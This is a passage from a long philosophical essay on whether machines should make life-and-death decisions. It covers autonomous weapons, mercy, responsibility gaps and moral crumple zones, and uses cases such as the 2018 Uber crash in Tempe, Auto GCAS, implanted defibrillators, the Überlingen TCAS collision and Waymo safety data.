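Many soldiers would fail this test. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin bases his case for autonomous weapons on soldiers' poor record of obeying the law of war, which he blames on self-preservation, fear, anger and frustration. Even a lawful shot may have a poor motive, as when a conscript fires because his friends are firing or his sergeant is watching. If a poor motive made the killing wrong, much of what soldiers do in a justified war would be wrong.

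It seems better to judge the killing separately from the killer, and to say that the racist soldier killed lawfully but is a bad man. But then the argument hardly applies to a machine, which has no character to condemn. Our reluctance to send the racist may also come from a suspicion that he will eventually break the rules. And if the machine is a tool, as an artillery shell is, the relevant reasons are those of the officer who sent it.

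Requiring the right reasons to be present where the target is chosen would condemn much more than autonomous weapons. Suppose a targeting program gives an officer a name and he approves it without knowing why the program chose it. His reason for the killing is that the program recommended it. *Can AI behave ethically during military crises* (2026), an article in *International Affairs*, suggests that decision-support software is an active participant in military decisions, not a passive tool. If that is right, having a human in the loop does not by itself meet the requirement.

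Miller's conclusion is more permissive than his premises suggest. He would prohibit weapons with the human out of the loop but allow some with a human on the loop, under restrictive conditions. Factors that he thinks make a weapon easier to accept include a small payload, a short range, and a battlefield of trenches that civilians left long ago. Yet a supervised weapon picks its targets by the same stand-ins as an unsupervised one. The supervisor's moral reasons can affect whether an attack goes ahead, but not whom the machine proposes to kill. Miller can answer that control is a matter of degree and that the supervisor has enough of it to be responsible, but whether she does depends on how much she can see and how long she has to decide.

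### Mercy

While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench and holding up his trousers with both hands. The law of war allowed him to shoot. In *Looking Back on the Spanish War*, Orwell wrote that he held his fire partly because of the trousers. He saw a man in that state as a fellow creature and did not feel like killing him.

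1. A permission to kill is not a duty to kill, and it can be good to spare someone whom one may lawfully kill.
2. To show mercy, one must be able to see a reason for holding back and act on it when nothing requires it.
3. A machine can hold back only when its design makes it do so.
4. Therefore something valuable is lost when machines replace soldiers, even if the machines never break a rule.

Heyns writes that soldiers bring depravity to war, but that some also show "grace and compassion". Designers might build machines that always meet the minimum standard for human conduct but never exceed it. He thinks that replacing soldiers with such machines might mean giving up hope of a better world.

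The person who is spared has less reason to care how it happened. Designers can set a machine to hold fire more often than the law requires because it has no life of its own to protect. Heyns himself notes that a robot could approach a suspicious stranger and shoot only if the stranger shot first, whereas a frightened soldier might fire at once. Such robots would not show mercy in the full sense, but they could leave more people alive than soldiers who are occasionally merciful.

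Mercy is also unreliable. A soldier who is free to spare an enemy may spare the one who looks like his brother and shoot the next. The freedom that lets him do better than the law requires also makes it easier for him to do worse. Orwell's choice is still admirable, but mercy is a weak basis for a rule about which weapons an army may use.

A political form of the argument is harder to answer. Rulers who want to massacre their own citizens need people to do it, and those people sometimes refuse. Heyns's report mentions the observation that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups, and warns that states could use them to suppress demonstrations and terrorise the population. More accurate machines would make this worse, because they would kill exactly the people the ruler wanted dead. However, this objection is to removing a check on those who give orders, and it depends on what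 such rulers would do with the machines, so it does not show that each killing by a machine is wrong in itself.

### Ten deaths or six

Heyns calls the question an "overriding consideration", meaning that if it is wrong to let machines decide who dies, no degree of competence can justify using them. If it is absolutely wrong in this way, the commander must either send the soldiers and expect four more wrongful deaths, or call off an otherwise justified attack.

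Asaro offers a way to avoid the choice. If a machine is better than people at telling civilians from combatants, he argues, it could advise soldiers instead of replacing them. If soldiers with that advice also killed only six civilians, the commander could respect dignity without causing more deaths. But if the soldiers ignored good advice or couldn't act on it in time, following Asaro's principle would again mean more expected civilian deaths.

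A less absolute view treats killing by machine as one bad thing among others. Suppose that having a machine decide on a person's death adds a wrong equal to *d* times that of a wrongful death. Heyns is explicit that the moral question covers attacks on enemy fighters as well as civilians, so the extra wrong applies to them too. If the attack kills *N* enemy fighters either way, the machines are the worse choice when

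6 + (6 + *N*)*d* > 10, that is, when *d* > 4/(6 + *N*).

If no enemy fighters died, *d* would have to exceed two-thirds to favour sending the soldiers, which is a great deal to claim for dignity. If 50 died, *d* would only need to exceed about 7 per cent, so even a modest concern for dignity could favour the soldiers. But if the soldiers were sent, four more civilians would be expected to die so that a person rather than a machine decided on the deaths of 50 fighters who would die anyway. This looks more like a reason to doubt that a machine's decision adds a wrong than a reason to send the soldiers.

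Many people who believe in dignity do not think that wrongs to different people add up in this way. Simpson and Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), share that doubt about totals but still defend some autonomous weapons. They ask whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and argue that some malfunctions that kill people could be permissible. If all 10,000 civilians in a town face the same risk, the machines lower each person's chance of a wrongful death from 10 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. But if the machines tend to mistake farm tools for rifles, farmers may be in more danger than before, and would then have a complaint even though total wrongful deaths have fallen.

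The townspeople would presumably prefer the lower risk. Sparrow gives this preference little weight because their consent is in many ways coerced. They can choose only between machines and badly trained nineteen-year-olds, and the army offering the choice is threatening them. He is right that such a preference cannot justify an attack. But the commander already has a justification for attacking and needs a reason to choose between two ways of doing it. The people who will bear the risk seem entitled to some influence over that choice.

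Sparrow also objects to using soldiers' record as the standard. A soldier who wrongly kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that others kill three. Sparrow argues that it is reasonable to demand perfect conduct from people even though they seldom manage it. This describes well what a soldier owes to civilians, but the commander still has to plan for what her soldiers will probably do, and she expects ten deaths.

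Jenkins and Purves, who helped make the argument from right reasons, replied to Sparrow in *Robots and Respect* (2016). They argue that if sending soldiers would be permissible, and machines could be expected to cause fewer civilian casualties, then sending the machines is consistent with an intuitive understanding of respect. Evidently they did not think a machine's lack of moral reasons was decisive. It could hardly be decisive here. Soldiers who wrongly kill ten civilians out of panic or malice are not acting for the right reasons either, so only the lawful killings would lose something if a machine carried them out.

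Mercy also changes the comparison, because a count of wrongful deaths leaves out the enemy fighters whom soldiers spare. Suppose the machines kill 6 civilians and 50 fighters, while the soldiers kill 10 civilians and 45 fighters, having spared five fighters they could lawfully have shot. The machines then kill fewer civilians but more people in total, 56 compared with 55. Nobody knows how often soldiers show this kind of mercy, and a more cautious machine might spare the five as well.

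On these figures, the case for sending the machines looks stronger. Concerns about dignity and acting for the right reasons might still decide a choice between options equally dangerous to civilians, and they might justify losing some military advantage to keep a person in charge. But it is much harder to see why they should justify four more wrongful deaths.

### Machines that decide whom to save

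A machine can also affect who dies by deciding whom to treat or rescue first. Heyns does not object to medical and rescue robots, such as surgical robots and machines that search for survivors. He accepts that they affect matters of life and death, but says that none of them makes a decision to kill. Asaro, however, lists the denial of healthcare among the automated decisions that people might oppose with similar arguments. When software ranks patients for the last ventilator, the patient at the bottom of the list may die because of the ranking, even though the software does not kill anyone.

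If the wrong is killing without understanding the value of a life, the argument does not apply to this software. A broader version, on which it is wrong to make any grave decision about a person without that understanding, covers too much. It would apply to an implanted defibrillator, which does not understand the value of its owner's life, yet it would be strange to feel insulted when the device restarted one's heart. The objection is more plausible when one patient loses so that another can live.

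Respect for patients' dignity may favour choosing between them by rule. Many transplant services rank patients partly by a points formula, which limits how far doctors can favour the patients they like. A patient may feel more respected by a rule that treats everyone alike than by a committee that discusses whether her life is worth saving. She still needs to be able to find out what the rule is and challenge its use in her case, which is Asaro's point about due process. She could not do so with a machine-learned ranking that nobody could explain, even if it saved more patients. Mercy also works differently when organs are scarce, because a doctor who moves one patient up the queue out of pity pushes someone else down.

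In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher, an Irish philosopher of law and technology, argues that it can sometimes be better to let a machine make a choice in which moral claims conflict and no option satisfies them all. For example, a doctor with one ventilator and two equally deserving patients will fail one of them whatever she does. People can deal with such choices by telling themselves there was a right answer, by passing the decision to someone else, or by accepting responsibility and living with the guilt and blame, but each of these has drawbacks. Danaher thinks that a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible, may sometimes be welcome because it spares people a burden, though others worry about such gaps.

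Heyns wants people to carry that burden because he thinks it restrains them. He argues that leaders who had personally made the central military decisions of the world wars went on to found the United Nations, and that nearly 70 years had since passed without a global war. This is weak evidence, because the leaders of the First World War also knew how destructive it had been and founded the League of Nations, yet another world war began about twenty years later. Still, guilt can do some good when the person who feels it could act differently next time. That is true of a general, who can order fewer attacks, but not of a doctor who has one ventilator and no way to get another in the middle of the night.

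Danaher's argument therefore suits rationing better than war, and it has limits even there. A minister who bought too few ventilators should not be able to blame the software that shared them out. People also still have to make the tragic choice of which patients the software should prioritise, such as the youngest or those most likely to recover. But they can take months over it, in public, without knowing which patients it will harm. That is probably easier to bear than choosing between two people in adjacent beds, and it may also be fairer to the patients.

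## Who is responsible when a machine's decision kills?

A doctor may be glad to let a machine decide who gets the last ventilator, as Danaher suggests, but when a machine kills someone by mistake, the family will usually want a person to answer for it. Some philosophers argue that often nobody can fairly be held responsible, and they call this a responsibility gap. Other writers fear that courts, employers and newspapers will always find somebody to blame, and that it will be whoever was closest to the machine.

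### The case for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. With ordinary products, the instructions determine who had that control. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody could have expected it.

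Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory don't fit this scheme. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had since changed its own parameters, and the building's owner had only switched it on. The error may not be a defect, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors to improve, so its designers must allow them.

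Matthias is right that a manufacturer cannot foresee a particular failure, but it may know very well how often failures happen. He considers such a statistic, that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance, and dismisses it because it guarantees nothing about any one lift. Yet people are regularly held responsible for statistical risks. We blame a drunk driver even though he doesn't know whom he will hit. Many systems now also learn before release and stay fixed until the next update, which gives testers a stable system to examine.

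In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing would frighten other troops. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom they should charge when the aircraft made the decision.

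If the programmers warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, the army took on the risk. Even if they gave no warning, the programmers built the system to learn and choose for itself, so it will make some choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their adult children do.

Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do with artillery, where the officer who gives the order accepts that some shells will miss. Sparrow finds this fair for the weapons of his day. But he thinks that if a weapon really chose its own targets, the commander's orders would influence what it did without determining it, and the more the weapon decided for itself, the less fair it would be to punish the commander.

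The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can punish only someone who can suffer, and whose suffering would trouble us if we later learned they were innocent. Cutting off a robot's electricity is not punishment in this sense. A robot that could be punished this way would be a moral person, and an army would gain nothing morally by sending such robots to die in place of its soldiers.

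Sparrow concludes that using these weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He regards this as the least we owe an enemy, and he thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to a weapon that would usually leave nobody to blame for the deaths it causes.

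Much of Sparrow's argument depends on an imagined aircraft that, unlike any weapon in service, might bomb prisoners from motives such as revenge. The argument requires a machine that is too independent for its commander to be responsible for what it does, but not independent enough to be responsible itself. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier. Children make their own decisions in battle, so the adults who send them do not fully control them, but the children are too young to be blamed.

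### Four replies

Simpson and Müller think that the comparison with child soldiers counts against Sparrow's argument. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in northern Uganda and neighbouring countries, and its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for the killings that followed. Likewise, senior officers and politicians who deploy a nearly autonomous weapon are responsible for what it does. Miller agrees, provided that they knew or should have known how unpredictable the weapon was, and he also holds designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information partly responsible. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, also argues against Sparrow that our moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for any wrongful killing by these weapons.

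This reply deals with reckless commanders, and Kony is an easy case because he wanted the killings. But suppose a commander has a weapon that did well in years of honest testing. She sends it against a legitimate target far from any civilians, and it bombs men who are trying to surrender. If she had sent a well-trained soldier and he had murdered them, we would blame him and probably not her. She is no guiltier for having sent a machine, but now there is no soldier to blame. Some of the gap Sparrow describes therefore remains, but it is much narrower, because it arises only when a commander releases a weapon carefully and it commits an atrocity that nobody could have expected.

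Another reply is that responsibility can be collective. Miller describes a drone strike in which a soldier reports a man digging, analysts study the video and conclude that he is planting a bomb, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each does one part, believing the others will do theirs, and all share the aim of killing the man only if he really is planting a bomb. Miller holds each person responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the death. If such a group caused a wrongful death, he would consider making the whole unit criminally liable, with heavier punishment for those who contributed more.

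Joint responsibility is useful when several people each did something slightly wrong and no single fault explains the death. It fits a drone crew better than it fits a programmer who wrote part of the software six years earlier for a different aircraft. But if everyone in the careful commander's chain did the job properly, there is no fault to divide among them.

Miller also proposes assigning responsibility in advance. An institution can create a role, attach duties to it and hold whoever fills it to account for neglecting them. Simpson and Müller show how this works for a bridge. The engineer must build it to withstand specified loads and weather, an official must inspect it, and drivers must obey the weight limit. The driver is responsible if a seven-ton lorry breaks a bridge with a five-ton limit, and the builders are responsible if it breaks because they put too much sand in the concrete.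 Simpson and Müller would have public authorities specify how reliably a weapon must spare civilians, engineers build it to that standard, and commanders use it only in the conditions it was designed for.

Such rules keep each party from assuming that another is checking. They also let a legislature require a manufacturer to compensate victims without proof of fault, even if it took every precaution. But a duty to pay is different from guilt. If a state imprisoned an officer for a death that no care could have prevented, because her job description made her responsible, it would commit the injustice that worried Sparrow.

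The last reply accepts that a responsibility gap may remain. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a sound bridge, nobody is to blame for the deaths, and we do not stop building bridges. Simpson and Müller would permit an army to use robots only if a civilian's risk of wrongful death is lower than it would be with an all-human army, and as low as the technology allows. They compare the robots to a dam built above a flood-prone village. The dam might burst, but the villagers have no complaint if it makes them less likely to drown.

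The comparison is sound for a single attack, but villagers can expect only one dam, whereas weapons that put no soldiers at risk may lead to more attacks. If machines wrongly kill six civilians in an attack where soldiers would have killed ten, but a government orders two attacks instead of one because it risks no soldiers, the expected toll rises from ten to twelve. A responsibility gap could also raise *r*₂ over time, because people who never answer for errors have less reason to find and correct them. A death for which nobody is to blame is easier to accept if someone still has a duty to investigate it, explain it to the family and withdraw the weapon if necessary.

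### The nearest human

In practice, people usually find someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studies accidents in which the public blamed an operator who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argues that the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and its designers by absorbing the blame.

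One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generators. The operators concluded from their readings that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline, although management had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

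Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and one pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on that aircraft. Elish points out that regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, an accident that arises from the interaction between the machine and the pilot can only be the pilot's failure. For decades, American regulations have also made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even as computers took over more of the flying. Assigning responsibility in advance can thus create a crumple zone if the person responsible loses the power to act but remains responsible.

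The public does not always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the public blamed the software and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and because the story became public only after months of investigation. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and televised, and when they visibly did something. Elish writes about public perceptions, mostly American, not legal liability. She also accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made serious errors, so her concept alone isn't enough to determine how much blame an operator deserves.

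### Tempe, Arizona

A Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg at 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had recorded what its software was doing.

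| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Labelled her a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Labelled her "other" again, treated her as stationary and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Labelled her a bicycle and recognised that a collision was imminent, but held off braking for a second |
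| 0.2 | Began to slow down gently and sounded an alert |

The software in Uber's experimental autonomous vehicle never identified the woman the car killed as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path, according to NTSB findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. Uber's designers had not accounted for people who cross outside crosswalks. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily into the car's lane.

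Uber disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever the self-driving software was in control. It had also restricted its own software's braking, which KPBS (2019) reported was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. The developers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve for no reason. The one-second delay gave the software time to check that the danger was real and the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded until the delay ended. At about 40 miles an hour, a car covers some 21 metres in 1.2 seconds and needs roughly that distance or a little more to stop on a dry road. Hard braking 1.2 seconds before impact might not have saved Herzberg, but the car would have hit her much more slowly. Uber had accepted a greater risk of missing real dangers in order to reduce false alarms, and it relied on the operator to catch what the software missed.

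The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video on a mobile device. Her lawyers later said that she was only listening to it and was looking at work messages on another phone. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and its test unit had no formal safety plan. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors, and attributed them to an inadequate safety culture.

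Days after the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the operator, Vasquez. In March 2019, the Arizona prosecutor who reviewed the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Prosecutors charged no engineer or manager. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter soon after her death.

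Vasquez bore some of the responsibility. Her job was to watch the road, she could have braked at any moment, and the NTSB thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. But Uber had already assigned the duty of catching the software's mistakes to the employee with the least say over how many it would make. The state punished only her, although others had switched off the emergency braking, removed the second operator and left one person alone with a task at which attention is known to fade. There was no responsibility gap in Tempe, because several people had made identifiable decisions knowing that the software was unfinished, and Miller's concept of joint responsibility would apply well to them.

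### A verdict against the manufacturer

A jury in Miami divided the blame differently in August 2025. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. While he was reaching for a phone he had dropped, the car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault, partly because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

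The jurors found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. They set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company, bringing its total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused its request to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial.

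The two drivers had behaved in much the same way, and both had admitted fault. The outcomes differed largely because one case was criminal and the other civil. A criminal court has to find a particular defendant guilty beyond reasonable doubt, and it is hard to prosecute a company for bad practices. A civil jury can divide the blame between the driver, for looking away, and the manufacturer, for making it likely that he would. The division is rough, but it is closer to the truth than blaming only one of them. Civil suits are of little use in war, however, because the families of civilians killed by a foreign army can seldom sue that army or the company that made its weapons.

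### What an approver adds

Governments often promise that a person will approve every lethal decision, partly so that someone will be responsible. Amoroso and Tamburrini say this is one purpose of human control, which should act as an "accountability attractor". Elish records a more critical term for operators in this position, "liability sponges". Amoroso and Tamburrini also warn that people supervising very fast weapons could have only the illusion of control.

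Sparrow accepts that human approval would avoid his problem for a while. But he expects faster combat and jammed radio links to remove people from these decisions, and he sees a version of the problem even when people remain involved. A fighter pilot who cannot check her display may fire at an icon that software has wrongly marked as hostile, and Sparrow asks whether we can still hold her responsible. Matthias calls it a "trivial solution" to have an expert verify each diagnosis of a cancer-detecting program, because such programs are meant for places that have no expert.

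Whether an approver closes the gap therefore depends on what she could have done. If a careful person in her position would have had the information to spot the error, the time to think about it and the authority to refuse, then she can fairly be held responsible for approving it. Vasquez largely meets this test, because she only had to look up and brake. The pilot with the false icon does not, nor does an officer with a few seconds to judge a radar track he cannot inspect. Blaming either of them would be unfair, even if it gave a court someone to try.

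Even an approver who passes the test is responsible only for her own decision. The people who built the system, chose its settings and assigned her to it remain responsible for theirs. Having an approver can make it harder to hold them to account if investigators stop once they have found the person who gave approval.

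## When does waiting for a person cost lives?

Any rule that a person must approve a decision assumes that the person is available, quick enough and likely to be right. A fighter pilot who has blacked out cannot approve a manoeuvre, and a patient whose heart has stopped pumping cannot call a doctor. An airline crew that hears one order from a machine and the opposite from a controller may obey the wrong one. Engineers have built systems for all three emergencies, and the records of those systems are the best evidence that waiting for a person can cost lives.

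### A jet that pulls itself up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. Some pass out when a hard turn drains the blood from their brains, and others lose track of which way is up or concentrate too long on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of F-16 losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind. A warning may help a distracted pilot but not an unconscious one, so the US Air Force's research laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which steers the aircraft away from the ground by itself.

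The software stores a digital map of the terrain and continually calculates an escape manoeuvre from the aircraft's current speed, bank and dive angle. In this manoeuvre, the jet rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up hard. The system does nothing as long as the escape would clear the ground with a margin to spare. When any further delay would use up that margin, it takes the controls, flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but according to Defence Blog he can override the system.

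In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit describes a trainee from an allied country, call sign "Ocho", who lost consciousness in an F-16 and survived because the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the jet up. In declassified footage from an Arizona Air National Guard jet, included in SOFREP's *Unconscious F-16 pilot saved by the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the lead pilot shouts "Two recover!" to a wingman who could not hear him. This human supervisor had seen the danger and was giving the right order, but he could not control the wingman's jet.

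Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest published count, 13 pilots saved in 12 incidents. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. Both organisations helped to build the system, and counting a save means judging what would have happened without it. That is easy if the pilot was unconscious, but harder if he was awake and might have pulled up in time. The laboratory also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes, but this is an estimate rather than a recorded result.

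The Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. In November and December of that year, two other F-16 pilots became disoriented and died, one over the Gulf of Mexico and one on a landing approach in the Middle East.

Pilots had good reason to distrust a computer that could take the controls. They fly low on purpose, and a system that pulled up early would spoil attack runs or send a jet into the path of another in its formation. After a few early pull-ups, pilots would switch it off. The designers therefore gave it three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Air Combat Command states that the system should activate only when the jet would otherwise hit the ground.

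Late intervention made the second and third rules compatible. A conscious pilot who means to pull up will nearly always have started before the last possible moment, so if he hasn't, something is probably wrong. A human safety pilot could not wait that long, because he needs time to notice the danger and react. The computer can wait because it reacts almost at once. But if its map or its estimate of the aircraft's performance is wrong, it will have no time to try again.

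### When a defibrillator decides to shock

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's main chambers quiver instead of pumping. The patient passes out within seconds, and the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10 per cent for each minute without a shock. Few ambulances arrive in time to help much. An implanted defibrillator delivers the shock from inside the body, usually through a wire that runs into the heart.

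The device measures the time between heartbeats. If a cardiologist sets the threshold at 200 beats a minute, any interval shorter than 0.3 seconds counts as fast. One fast beat means little, so the device waits for a run of them, such as 30 of the last 40. At somewhat lower rates, it also checks whether the rhythm began suddenly, whether it is regular and whether the electrical signal has an abnormal shape. It does this because exercise or a fault in the upper chambers can make the heart race without putting the patient in immediate danger. The device may first try a burst of rapid pacing, which often stops a fast rhythm painlessly. If the fast rhythm continues, it charges for several seconds, usually checks the rhythm again and delivers the shock.

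Randomised trials have shown that implanted defibrillators save lives. In a trial published in 2005, Bardy and colleagues assigned 2,521 patients with heart failure to a defibrillator, a drug or a placebo. Over a median follow-up of nearly four years, about 29 per cent of the placebo group died, compared with 22 per cent of those with a defibrillator. In a 2021 study by Gold and colleagues, about 1,100 patients had a type of defibrillator that has no wire in the heart. The device ended 98.4 per cent of the dangerous episodes it treated, and about 4 per cent of the patients received an inappropriate shock within 18 months. In a trial by Knops and colleagues, 7 to 10 per cent of patients received an inappropriate shock over four years, depending on the type of device.

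A patient who gets an inappropriate shock is usually awake, and many describe it as a kick in the chest. In 2012 Moss and colleagues tested whether a higher threshold or a longer delay would help. They divided 1,500 people into three groups. The first group's defibrillators had conventional settings and began treatment 2.5 seconds after the heart reached 170 beats a minute. The second group's treated only rates of 200 or more, and the third group's waited up to a minute, depending on the rate. Over an average of 1.4 years, 20 per cent of the first group received inappropriate treatment (pacing or a shock), compared with 4 per cent of the second and 5 per cent of the third. In the first group 6.6 per cent of people died, compared with 3.2 per cent in the second. In the third group 4.9 per cent died, but the difference from the first group could have been chance.

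So the conventional devices had been acting too soon, as Auto GCAS would if it were set to intervene too early. But the useful delay lasted at most a minute, during which the device monitored the heart. Waiting for a doctor's approval would have taken longer and would often have killed the patient.

### Two orders over Lake Constance

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) in case air traffic controllers fail to keep them apart. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and, if a collision is less than about half a minute away, tells the pilots to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves, and German investigators quoted by FlightGlobal called the system "semi-automatic".

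On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. A DHL cargo Boeing with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at about 36,000 feet over southern Germany, in airspace that the Swiss company Skyguide controlled. A single controller was covering two workstations and noticed the conflict late.

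Within seconds of each other, the controller told the Tupolev to descend and TCAS told it to climb. TCAS also told the Boeing to descend, and its crew obeyed. The controller did not know about either TCAS order. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) reports that he repeated his instruction 14 seconds after first giving it, and that the Tupolev's captain acknowledged it and descended. About half a minute later, the two aircraft collided at 35,400 feet over the town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

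The German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) concluded that the planes would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. They probably would not have collided if both crews had ignored it, either. The Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 600 feet below it, which is far less than the normal separation but enough to avoid a collision. The controller's order was late but workable by itself. It became fatal because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

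The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule on whether to follow TCAS or the controller. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, notes that US regulations already required pilots to follow TCAS, while those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, did not settle the matter. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* points out that the official TCAS guide for pilots called the system a "back-up" to controllers, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller came first. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators criticised both the ambiguity and the Tupolev's pilots, but directed their broadest criticism at Skyguide.

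ICAO also had an earlier warning. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people on board nearly collided after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS. The pilots saw each other and avoided a collision, by 35 feet according to Albright, but the violent manoeuvre seriously injured 11 people. Japan's investigators asked ICAO for a clear rule, but did not publish their report until eleven days after Überlingen.

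In November 2003, ICAO ruled that pilots must follow a TCAS order even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots still carry out the manoeuvre but are no longer supposed to choose it, because coordination between aircraft works only if each crew can count on the other to obey.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Emergencies are rare in the air, but a driverless car constantly makes decisions that could hurt someone. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and researchers have compared their crash rates with those of human drivers over tens of millions of miles.

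*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's own researchers, is the newest peer-reviewed comparison of crash rates and covers 56.7 million miles. The taxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the human benchmark, which the researchers based on police-reported crashes and mileage from the areas where the taxis operate. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where human drivers often misjudge a gap or run a red light.

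*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study that is still a preprint, reports a similar result. The researchers worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund, and covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal government, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. To make the two comparable, the researchers read hundreds of crash reports and judged in each case whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

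By that standard, Waymo's cars were in 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a statistical margin of 60 to 75 per cent. It was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 3 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo's cars had only two crashes. Three crashes with cyclists were too few to show any difference. The researchers thought the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes.

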